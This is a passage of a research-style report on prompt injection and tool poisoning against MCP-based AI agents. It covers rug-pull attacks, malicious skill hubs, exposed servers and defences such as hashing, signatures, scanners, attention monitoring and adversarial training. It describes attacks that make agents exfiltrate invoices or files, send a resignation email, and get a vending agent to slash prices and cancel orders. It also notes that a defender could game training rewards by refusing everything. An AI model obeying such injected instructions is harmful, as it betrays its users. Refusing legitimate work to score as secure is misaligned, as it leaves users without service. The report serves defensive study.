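| Saved memory | Later in the task, or in a later conversation | Anyone whose text the agent saved |
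| Messages from other agents | During the task | Whoever controls or has misled the other agent |

A server can describe its tools with short labels called annotations, such as read-only or destructive. These help a host decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but a hostile server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. In the random draw from the registry, 122 servers annotated none of their tools and 72 annotated all of them.

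In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 test, which used fixed texts, attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of valid runs, slightly less often than attacks through ordinary descriptions (27.2%). Attacks on the agent's memory succeeded in 11.5%. Attacks through a tool's arguments succeeded most often, in 51.9%, and were also the most successful kind in *MCPTox*.

These differences are weaker evidence about the entry points than they seem. The 24.3% and 51.9% each rest on a little over 200 runs, about what a single scenario produces across 12 configurations and 18 models, so a different text might have reversed the order. The notification test (10.0%) used a tool description that made claims about the notification channel, not the channel itself.

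### Memory, configuration files and skills

An attack on an agent without memory has to work before the conversation ends. *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, a newsletter about Microsoft's security products, points out that when an agent saves notes, an attacker can plant text that affects its reasoning after the original source is gone. By then the user is less likely to be watching for an attack.

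Shaikh and Montaruli note that servers reach users through shared configuration files as well as deliberate installation. If a team shares its settings, one person's decision to add a server can put that server's tool descriptions into everyone's agent.

Installable skills are a newer part of the attack surface. A skill is typically a folder with a file of instructions for a particular job, such as summarising a spreadsheet, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that the agent loads the instructions into its context and carries them out with its own privileges. People publish skills on hubs such as ClawHub, which are much like phone app stores.

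A malicious skill can do harm through its scripts, which are conventional malware, or through its instructions, which need no code. In one example from the same study, the last step of a spreadsheet skill makes the agent upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that an attacker can also use a skill's name and description to make an agent choose it, as with tool metadata. Unlike a tool description, a skill's instructions are supposed to direct the agent at length, so an extra step stands out less.

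### Other agents and websites

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an agent that has accepted hostile text can pass it on. Shaikh and Montaruli include this among their classes but acknowledge that their experiments cover it only to a limited extent.

Websites are becoming tool providers too. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, so that the agent can, for example, search a shop's stock without clicking through the pages. Visiting the page makes its tool descriptions available to the agent, even if the user installs nothing.

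Manic (2026), in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents*, sees the main danger in honest sites whose tools pass on users' comments, though a malicious site could also write hostile tool descriptions. If a shop offers a tool that fetches product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the agent. This is the older form of indirect injection, which arrives through a tool's output. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, make the same point about ordinary web pages, where contributors as well as owners can embed instructions.

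### Exposed and changing servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone on the internet can reach. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines, sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and kept the 7,973 that responded correctly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 used a fixed key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing their password.

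Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in the earlier survey. The earlier survey's 40.55% figure is not comparable, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. The two studies also found their servers in different ways, so even the OAuth figures are not strictly comparable.

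Such counts go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later. Totals also vary. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April, while Padilla cites Censys data showing more than 21,000 public endpoints by May. The gap seems more likely to come from different counting methods than from such rapid growth.

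A server that requires no login lets strangers use its tools but normally doesn't let them rewrite the tools' descriptions, so an open server is not necessarily a poisoned one. It could still become a route for injection if strangers can store text there that other people's agents later read.

The number of public servers with poisoned descriptions is harder to establish. Kraishan's scanner recovered 69,027 tool declarations from source code and searched them for eight types of weakness, including hidden instructions (tool poisoning). Kraishan then checked a sample of the findings by hand to correct for false alarms. Only 56% of the sampled findings were genuine, and the sample covered the other seven types of weakness but not tool poisoning.

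The census gives better information about changes to servers, which make rug pulls possible. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so without any identifier changing. For 370 servers (4.2%), the address moved to a different host while the registered name stayed the same. Most of these changes are presumably routine. The figures exclude changes to tool descriptions, because the registry does not store tool definitions. Servers with more stars on the code-hosting site GitHub were only slightly less likely to have a serious weakness, so popularity is a poor guide to security.

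### MCP's revision of 28 July 2026

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol changed how clients and servers connect and log in, but not the content of tool descriptions. Previously, a client opened a session with a server, and the server could keep a record of what happened in it. The revision removed sessions, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

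One consequence is that a server may no longer vary its list of tools between connections or alter it as a side effect of other requests. A server that obeys the specification therefore can't show a clean list to a reviewer's connection and a different one to a user with the same credentials. A hostile server can ignore the specification, and even an obedient one may change its list over time or tailor it to the requester's permissions. Clients must now subscribe if they want to be notified of changes, and each list comes with a period during which the client may reuse its saved copy.

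A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model a handle, a short string that the model passes back in later calls. Handles sit in the conversation, where hostile text could expose or replace them. Kale warns that anyone who can read or insert a handle may be able to use it like a stolen credential. The specification makes two non-binding recommendations. Servers should check the caller's permission every time a handle is used, and servers without logins, which accept a handle from anyone who has it, should use unguessable strings that expire.

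The revision makes the login rules stricter. When a login service sends its identity, the client must check it against the one recorded at the start, and the client may not reuse credentials with a different service. The revision also begins to phase out dynamic client registration, which lets new clients register automatically. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in that mechanism on 96.6% of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully. Dynamic registration will keep working for compatibility, and the new deprecation policy guarantees at least twelve months before any removal.

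The revision also stops servers from requesting information from the client except in reply to a call. Akamai, a network security company, credits the revision with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but expects new abuse of handles, long-running tasks and interactive interfaces. These interfaces come from an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a server supply a small web page for the host to display. Kale describes how an attacker could use a tool to store a script that runs when another user opens the page, though the host limits the damage by isolating the page.

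Two servers may still offer tools with the same name. The specification recommends that hosts add a server identifier to tell them apart, and warns that the name a server gives itself may not be unique.

### Demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities

The attacks that Invariant Labs published in 2025 were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own machines. On 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described a scenario closer to ordinary business use, in which a finance team's agent can consult a list of approved suppliers, handle email and call a third-party server that checks suppliers' bank details. In a rug pull, an update to that server changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that people see, and the host does not ask for fresh approval. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary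 of them in its call to the third-party server. The analyst receives a normal answer.

Every step in this chain uses a permission the team had granted, so Microsoft expects that default configurations may not raise an alert. The company says the techniques were "observed in 2026" against a growing range of business agents. It gives no number of cases or success rate and withholds details of any affected organisation. The scenario is therefore an illustration, and the claim about real use is hard to assess.

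Disclosed vulnerabilities are weaknesses that somebody has found and reported, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Padilla reported 68 in the 414 servers tested, of which 19 are public and 49 remain confidential while the servers' owners fix them. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a larger study, ran an automated analyser on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and 124 of the 150 reports checked were confirmed. Many of the flaws in Padilla's list are familiar from ordinary websites, such as database commands inserted into a form field. An attacker can exploit these by sending requests straight to the server, without misleading a model.

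Tool poisoning is easy to miss in such lists because software makers often don't regard it as a vulnerability. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about poisoned or altered tools and related validation gaps to four organisations, and all five were rejected. The maintainers of MCP's software kit answered that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain said its library is meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft, replying about its AutoGen framework, said an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. Each answer is reasonable when the user has good grounds to trust the server, but people also install servers from public registries where nobody has established such grounds.

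### Criminals and malicious skills

The clearest criminal campaign, ClawHavoc, used skills rather than MCP descriptions. The security company Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, including 677 to one account. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallet data from Windows and Mac computers.

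The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. To publish, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, so trying again took almost no effort. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) lists deceptive installers, disguised system commands and credential theft among the campaign's techniques. The campaign is good evidence that criminals will use agent marketplaces, but weaker evidence about how often hidden instructions mislead a model, because much of the damage came from conventional malware.

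Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed its cases by running suspicious skills and reviewing them by hand. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) focuses mainly on skills that hide a harmful payload behind a useful function, and separates them from openly malicious ones. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) classified marketplace listings as benign, suspicious or malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an earlier study that confirmed cases by how the skills behaved.

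| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | about 6,300 | 206 | 3.3% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (hidden payloads only) | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |

The falling shares do not form a trend, since the studies cover different marketplaces and dates. Counts also depend on removals and on a few publishers. Of the 627 skills confirmed in a snapshot of ClawHub from 20 April, only 23 could still be identified in the registry on 15 July, and the two accounts that had published most of the 627 had lost all of theirs. A few publishers can raise the count sharply, and a moderator can reverse the rise just as fast. Copies distort the count further, because *Exploring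 the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or account.

### Why detections can rise when successful attacks do not

Reports of indirect prompt injection on the web are also increasing. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* announces a fivefold rise between March and May 2026, which Check Point Research, the security company's research arm, describes more exactly as a rise in detections of longer malicious payloads. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, though none was particularly sophisticated. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents.

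These figures count hostile text that somebody found, not agents that obeyed it. They also concern material that agents read, rather than tool descriptions.

Counts of hostile text need care because searches for it also match harmless text. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month, concentrating on static sites such as blogs and forums and leaving out social media. Its first search for typical injection phrases returned mostly harmless matches from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so it added further filters. Skill scanners have the same problem on a smaller scale. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that 627 of 2,473 candidates were malicious, and *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 of 620.

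Suppose a company inspects $N$ texts, a share $h$ of them hostile. If its detector catches a share $s$ of the hostile texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the number of detections is

$$D = N\,[\,h s + (1-h) f\,].$$

If a share $r$ of the $Nh$ hostile texts mislead an agent, $Nhr$ attacks succeed. The number of detections depends on how much the company inspects and how good its detector is, neither of which affects whether an agent obeys a given text.

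In a hypothetical first month, the company inspects a million texts. One in 10,000 is hostile. The detector catches 40% of the hostile texts and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, which gives about 140 detections. If 10% of the hostile texts succeed, there are 10 successful attacks. Some months later, the company has more customers and inspects three million texts, and an improved detector catches 80% of the hostile ones. The share of hostile texts and the false alarm rate are unchanged, but there are now about 540 detections. If better models have cut the success rate to 2%, the number of successful attacks has fallen to 6.

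The reverse can also happen. An attack that no detector recognises adds nothing to $D$, however many agents it misleads. For example, a scanner of web pages misses a poisoned tool description that it never inspects.

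## Can checking tool descriptions before use stop these attacks?

A tool can be checked when someone installs its server, when the server first sends its definitions, each time it resends them, and after the model writes a call but before the host runs it. Each published check stops some attacks, and several add almost no overhead. None can reliably recognise a malicious description, mainly because legitimate descriptions also tell the model what to do. Except where noted, the measurements below come from static attacks.

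### Vetting the publisher

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) advises organisations that use MCP to choose servers that are still maintained, because developers have abandoned many popular ones, and to reserve their strictest code audits for new servers. It also suggests running servers locally where possible and keeping an internal registry of approved ones.

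Vetting can keep out a poisoned calculator from an unknown publisher, but it takes skilled staff and limits the choice of tools. Kraishan's census of the public registry found that popularity is a poor substitute for vetting. Using a local copy fixed at one version also prevents the publisher from changing the tool's description remotely. But the NSA also tells organisations to install security patches promptly, and each new version needs another review.

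A review at installation also can't show what a server will do later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers at Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a poisoned one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages.

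### Signing tool definitions

A digital signature lets a client verify who wrote a tool definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures to MCP through an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The publisher keeps a private key and shares the matching public key, for example through a trusted registry. For each version of a tool, the publisher signs the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions together. The client uses the public key to confirm that the publisher signed exactly this text. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to run it.

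Signatures stop impersonation. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a company's document scanner. Without signatures, the client can't tell the copy from the original. To forge the company's signature, the attacker would need its private key.

Bhatt and colleagues say that ETDI counters tool poisoning, by which they mean a tool posing as a trusted one. A signature is much less help against hostile instructions in a tool's own metadata. An attacker can sign a poisoned description with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The signature does link the description to an identity, so a central login service could revoke the attacker's credentials once someone discovers the attack. A signature on the definition also doesn't cover the program behind it, which can start copying data while the description stays the same.

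Signing also requires publishers to protect their keys and clients to verify signatures, and neither gains much until the other takes part. Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration but did not measure how many attacks it stops. In their ETDI design, a server can announce its support for signatures in the opening handshake, but the Model Context Protocol dropped that handshake in July 2026.

### Comparing a description with the approved version

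A host can detect a rug pull by storing a hash of each definition when the user approves it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. If $d_0$ is the approved definition and $d_t$ is the one the server sends later, the host accepts the tool only if

$$H(d_t) = H(d_0).$$

Suppose a user approves a calculator on day 1, and the server sends its definition again on day 30. The letters stand for fingerprints.

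| Case | Day 1 | Day 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tool, no change | A | A | Accepted |
| Honest tool, updated | A | B | Stopped until the user approves it |
| Rug pull | A | C | Stopped until the user approves it |
| Poisoned from the start | P | P | Accepted |

In the rug pull, the new description contains text about the user's email tool, so its fingerprint differs from the stored one and the host can stop it before it reaches the model. In the last case, that text was already there on day 1. The host stored the fingerprint of a poisoned description, and every later copy passes the check because a match shows only that the description hasn't changed since approval.

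The calculation takes little compute, but a legitimate update causes the same mismatch as a malicious one. ETDI handles this partly through version numbers. If the text has changed but the version number has not, the client records possible tampering. Whether or not the version number has changed, the client asks the user to approve the tool again. Users who frequently see these requests may start approving them without reading, and Bhatt and colleagues list the design of the approval requests among the challenges for adoption.

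Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that frameworks compare hashes too. All twelve configurations in their study request the tool list at most once per session, so a framework would have to save its hashes between sessions. They left testing this check to future work, and how often it would interrupt ordinary users is unknown.

### Rejecting duplicate names

Some attacks give a malicious tool the same name as a trusted one. The NSA warns that clients may choose between the two unpredictably and run the attacker's tool. Pydantic AI refuses to load tools with duplicate names. This blocked 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the ones that reused a legitimate name.

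The other 31 scenarios were unaffected, and an attacker can avoid the check by choosing a new name. The check can also block legitimate tools, since two unrelated servers may both offer a tool called `search`. Adding a server identifier to each name, as the MCP specification recommends, removes the ambiguity and lets both tools load. But a malicious copy can then load under its own label, and the model still reads its description.

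The benefit of rejecting duplicates is hard to judge from comparisons with other frameworks. In five of the twelve configurations, the standard software would have failed or dropped one of the two definitions. The researchers instead merged the lists themselves and kept the malicious version. That was reasonable for testing how the models responded, but some of those attacks might have failed in ordinary use.

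### Scanning the text

A scanner checks a tool's description for signs of an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three simple rules, which looked for instructions involving other tools or web addresses, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, including GitHub's server and the MCP project's own examples.

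| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any rule | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Every detection came from the rule about instructions. In the 25 scenarios that passed, the attacker's text was either outside the description or in a form the rules did not cover.

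Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately named another tool on the same server. For example, a file-reading tool may direct the model to a different tool for text files. Shadowing also works by mentioning another tool, so it is hard to distinguish from legitimate guidance by wording alone. A filter that rejected every such mention might catch more attacks, but it would also remove guidance that helps a model choose between similar tools. Without the rule about instructions, the scanner would flag only three or four harmless descriptions, but it would reject just two of the 45 scenarios.

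A false alarm rate of 7.2% is high for something that runs on every tool. A user with five honest servers and eight tools on each would have about three of the 40 tools flagged. The problem is worse in a large registry, where hostile descriptions are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 descriptions are hostile, and the scanner catches them at the same rate as it rejected scenarios. It would then flag about four hostile descriptions and 719 harmless ones, so a reviewer would find one real attack in every 160 or so alerts. (The rate itself is uncertain. With only 125 harmless descriptions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%.)

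The scenarios were fixed texts that nobody had revised to avoid the scanner. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that optimised tool descriptions misled agents despite the filters they tested. Scanning can still be worthwhile because it takes few resources and stops the most direct attacks. The NSA similarly regards security proxies that inspect MCP traffic as a partial protection that is still maturing, and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

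### Inspecting the model's attention

*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what influenced the model instead of judging the text. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token in its context a weight, called attention. After the model writes a tool call but before the host runs it, MindGuard combines these weights to estimate how strongly the user's request and each tool description influenced the call. Several of the researchers also worked on the MCPTox benchmark.

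For each tool $s$ that the agent did not call, MindGuard calculates

$$\alpha_s = \frac{w_s}{w_{\text{user}} + w_{\text{called}}}.$$

Here $w_s$ is the influence of that tool's description, $w_{\text{user}}$ is the influence of the user's request, and $w_{\text{called}}$ is the influence of the description of the tool the agent called. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names $s$ as the source. It checks the choice of tool and the arguments separately.

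Take the earlier example of an email that a calculator's description redirected. If the calculator's influence on the recipient argument were 0.5, the user's 0.3 and the email tool's 0.2, the ratio would be 1.0. In an ordinary call with values of 0.03, 0.6 and 0.3, it would be about 0.03. (These numbers are invented.)

The choice of threshold determines how many attacks MindGuard catches and how often it raises a false alarm. These are its results on cases from MCPTox with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in reasoning mode:

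| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms when the model ignored a poisoned description | False alarms with no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

This is a much better trade-off than the text scanner's, though the scanner's rates are per scenario and per description, while these are per call. Across the five models tested, average precision was 94–99% when the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned description. It was 82–98% in the harder test, where the model had seen a poisoned description and ignored it. Average precision summarises performance over all thresholds, so it is not the share of alerts that are correct at any one threshold.

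MindGuard adds less than a second per call and uses no extra tokens. The main obstacle is that only the model's provider, or an organisation that runs an open model itself, can read the attention weights. A developer who uses a commercial model over the internet would have to wait for the provider to offer the check. The tests also covered only open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The ratio covers only tools that the agent did not call. Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary permission controls would stop a malicious tool from doing serious harm when the agent calls it directly. MindGuard therefore offers no protection against attacks such as ToolHijacker, in which the attacker writes a tool description that gets the agent to call the attacker's own tool. Legitimate descriptions that refer to other tools might also raise the ratio, much as they trigger the text scanner.

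Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a tool call without attracting attention, especially when the attacker can't see the model's weights. They acknowledge that this is not a proof, and they did not test it with an adaptive attack. This gap matters because adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, although those attacks did not use tool descriptions.

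### Who should check the descriptions?

None of the twelve configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli audited checked tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, limited their length or compared them with earlier versions, although several of these checks are simple.

Some frameworks had features that a user might mistake for a check of tool descriptions. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it doesn't show which description prompted the call. The sandbox in smolagents limits the damage that running code can do and doesn't check descriptions. Pydantic AI verifies that a schema has the right structure, but a poisoned description can also have the right structure.

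The four organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports relied on three different arguments.

Deepset, the company behind the framework Haystack, took the same position as Microsoft did on AutoGen, that MCP servers are trusted configuration and users should vet them like any other outside service. This argument is strong when a server runs on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, because a malicious server may be able to read files directly, without misleading a model. The argument is weaker for a remote server, which normally receives only what the agent sends but can use a poisoned description to influence the user's other tools. Deepset did agree to make its documentation clearer.

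LangChain's argument that a library should pass data on unchanged has some merit. Developers need to know that a library won't silently alter or discard what a server sends, and the scanner's false alarms show how a built-in filter could break legitimate tools. But the argument doesn't rule out comparing hashes, which leaves the text unchanged and doesn't require judging its meaning. LangChain also rejected a second report, that its software skips schema validation for MCP tools, saying this behaviour is intended.

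The maintainers of MCP's software kit prefer hosts to review tool calls because the attacker controls any notification of a rug pull and can withhold it. However, a host that compares hashes does not need the notification. Reviewing calls also covers attacks from every source, including tool outputs, but it works only if the reviewer sees the full arguments and can tell when one is wrong. In the original Cursor demonstration, the confirmation dialog hid the stolen key.

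Each reply leaves the work to somebody else, and Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody in the chain takes responsibility. Microsoft's own guidance shows how the assumption that servers are trusted can fail. *MCP03*, a guide for users of its Azure cloud service, presents as realistic a case in which a developer finds a useful server on GitHub without knowing that its metadata is poisoned. The guide and the AutoGen reply don't strictly contradict each other, since the guide is advice for customers and the reply is about what counts as a bug. But under the AutoGen policy, the framework would not protect the developer in the guide.

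### Guidance from OWASP, the NSA and MCP

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes tool poisoning as item MCP03 in its *MCP Top 10* list of risks, which is still in beta. Its definition is broader than the usual one because it covers compromised tool outputs as well as metadata. A separate OWASP guide for server developers requires signed tool definitions and strict input validation, according to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch. A malicious publisher has no reason to follow such a guide, so signatures protect users only if hosts refuse or restrict unsigned tools.

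Besides vetting, the NSA's guidance, which is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, recommends adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. It also advises caution when agents discover new tools automatically, unless they can verify where the tools came from. It warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities without new approval.

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) warns about untrusted descriptions and states that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. It also requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, though each client still has to decide for itself which servers to trust. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) says that MCP defines no binding security requirements at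 all, which is too strong given these rules. That document is one person's draft proposal to an internet standards body, not an adopted standard.

Annotations from a trusted server could make consent requests less tiresome for users. The Model Context Protocol blog suggests that a host might approve read-only tools automatically and ask only about destructive ones. A 2026 charter for a Model Context Protocol interest group lists a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels as a draft. It also lists how annotations should relate to security as an open question.

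## Can models be trained to resist stronger attacks?

Besides checking tool descriptions, developers can train the model to ignore hostile instructions and continue with the user's task. This has made recent models much harder to mislead, at least for the attackers that developers use in training. The published methods place the hostile text in users' messages, web pages, files or tool outputs. None of the methods described below trains on poisoned tool descriptions.

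### Ranking the sources of text

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer labels each piece of text in the model's context with a privilege level, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives four example levels: system messages, developers' messages, users' messages and tool responses.

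Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a tax return to a stranger. The message reaches the model as a tool response, so its instruction ranks below the user's request. The agent should summarise the email without forwarding anything.

A model learns this ranking from examples, so it can still fail on text unlike anything in its training. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, discovered one type of direct attack that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the time, even though GPT-5.1 had learned the ranking. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, resisted the same type of attack 95.9% of the time.

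### Preference training on fixed injections

SecAlign and Meta SecAlign train a model on pairs of answers to inputs that contain an injection. According to *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to prefer the answer to the legitimate instruction over the answer to the injected one.

Let $x$ be the input, $y^+$ the answer to the user and $y^-$ the answer to the attacker. Write $\pi$ for the probability that the model gives an answer and $\pi_0$ for that probability before training. A common form of preference training increases

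$$m = \ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}.$$

This margin starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and divides the probability of the bad one by ten, $m$ rises to $\ln 20$, or about 3.

The weakness is that developers write or collect the example injections before training starts, so the model isn't exposed to an attacker that adapts to it until somebody tests or attacks it. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign in nearly every case.

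### Training against an attacker that also learns

Adversarial training tries to fix this by updating the attacks. The developer looks for attacks that work on the current model, trains the model to resist them, and then looks for new ones.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI applied this to the agent in its web browser, Atlas. OpenAI trained a language model with reinforcement learning to write injections. This model could test an attack in a simulator before settling on it, and could read the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show users that reasoning, and hoped the extra information would help it find weaknesses before outsiders did. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

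OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. The announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the update. OpenAI wrote in it that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### How GPT-Red trains attackers and defenders together

GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve by competing with each other.

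Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as finding a document or fixing software. The training system gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a goal, such as sending out private data, and chooses where it may place text, usually in one tool response. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks then reject any final version that a real attacker could not have carried out. The defender continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome.

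GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that it may alter. After a test, it sometimes also receives a record of everything the defender did, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words. Few outside attackers would get this much feedback.

#### Why the defender must finish the task

Let $s$ be 1 if the attacker reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the defender completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. For a valid attack, a simplified version of the rewards for indirect injection is

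$$r_{\text{attacker}} = s, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-s)\,c.$$

An invalid attack earns the attacker nothing. If the attack fails but the defender abandons the task, neither side earns a reward.

Without the factor $c$, a defender could get full marks by refusing every request or ignoring everything its tools return, which would make it very secure but useless. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the training left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected. OpenAI also tested whether the model had started to refuse legitimate requests, and concluded that its resistance did not come from refusing by default.

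#### Search, training compute and environments

Wallace and colleagues increased three things together, including how much the attacker searches before it submits an attack. In a smaller experiment with an attacker that had no special training, they compared independent attempts with attempts that built on earlier results. For the same number of queries, building on earlier results worked better, most clearly when the attacker had many queries.

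They also scaled up the self-play. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was then trained with about as much computing as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In smaller experiments on direct injection, defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more resistant to unfamiliar attacks than defenders that trained against an unchanging one. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had not just learned the weaknesses of its latest opponent.

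The number of defenders also matters. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. The researchers therefore used several defenders with different strengths, which forced the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses.

The last ingredient was a wide range of training environments. OpenAI already had many tasks for teaching its models to browse, write code, read email and call functions. The researchers turned these into security exercises by letting the attacker alter one part of the material. New kinds of task for ordinary training can be converted in the same way.

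#### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could attack situations outside its training by rebuilding scenarios from the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%.

The paper plots this comparison and labels the measure an average attack success rate, while the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios. The 13% is therefore not necessarily the most that the competitors could achieve together.

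GPT-Red's special training also accounts for only part of its lead. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and, like ToolHijacker, practised on a stand-in, in this case a simulation. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

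#### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that the Sol version failed one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. It also reports that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Both tests put the attack in a message with less authority than the instruction it is meant to override, and neither measures attacks through tool outputs.

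For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues ran several tests, with very different results:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Stored human attacks from the Gray Swan competition | 0% |
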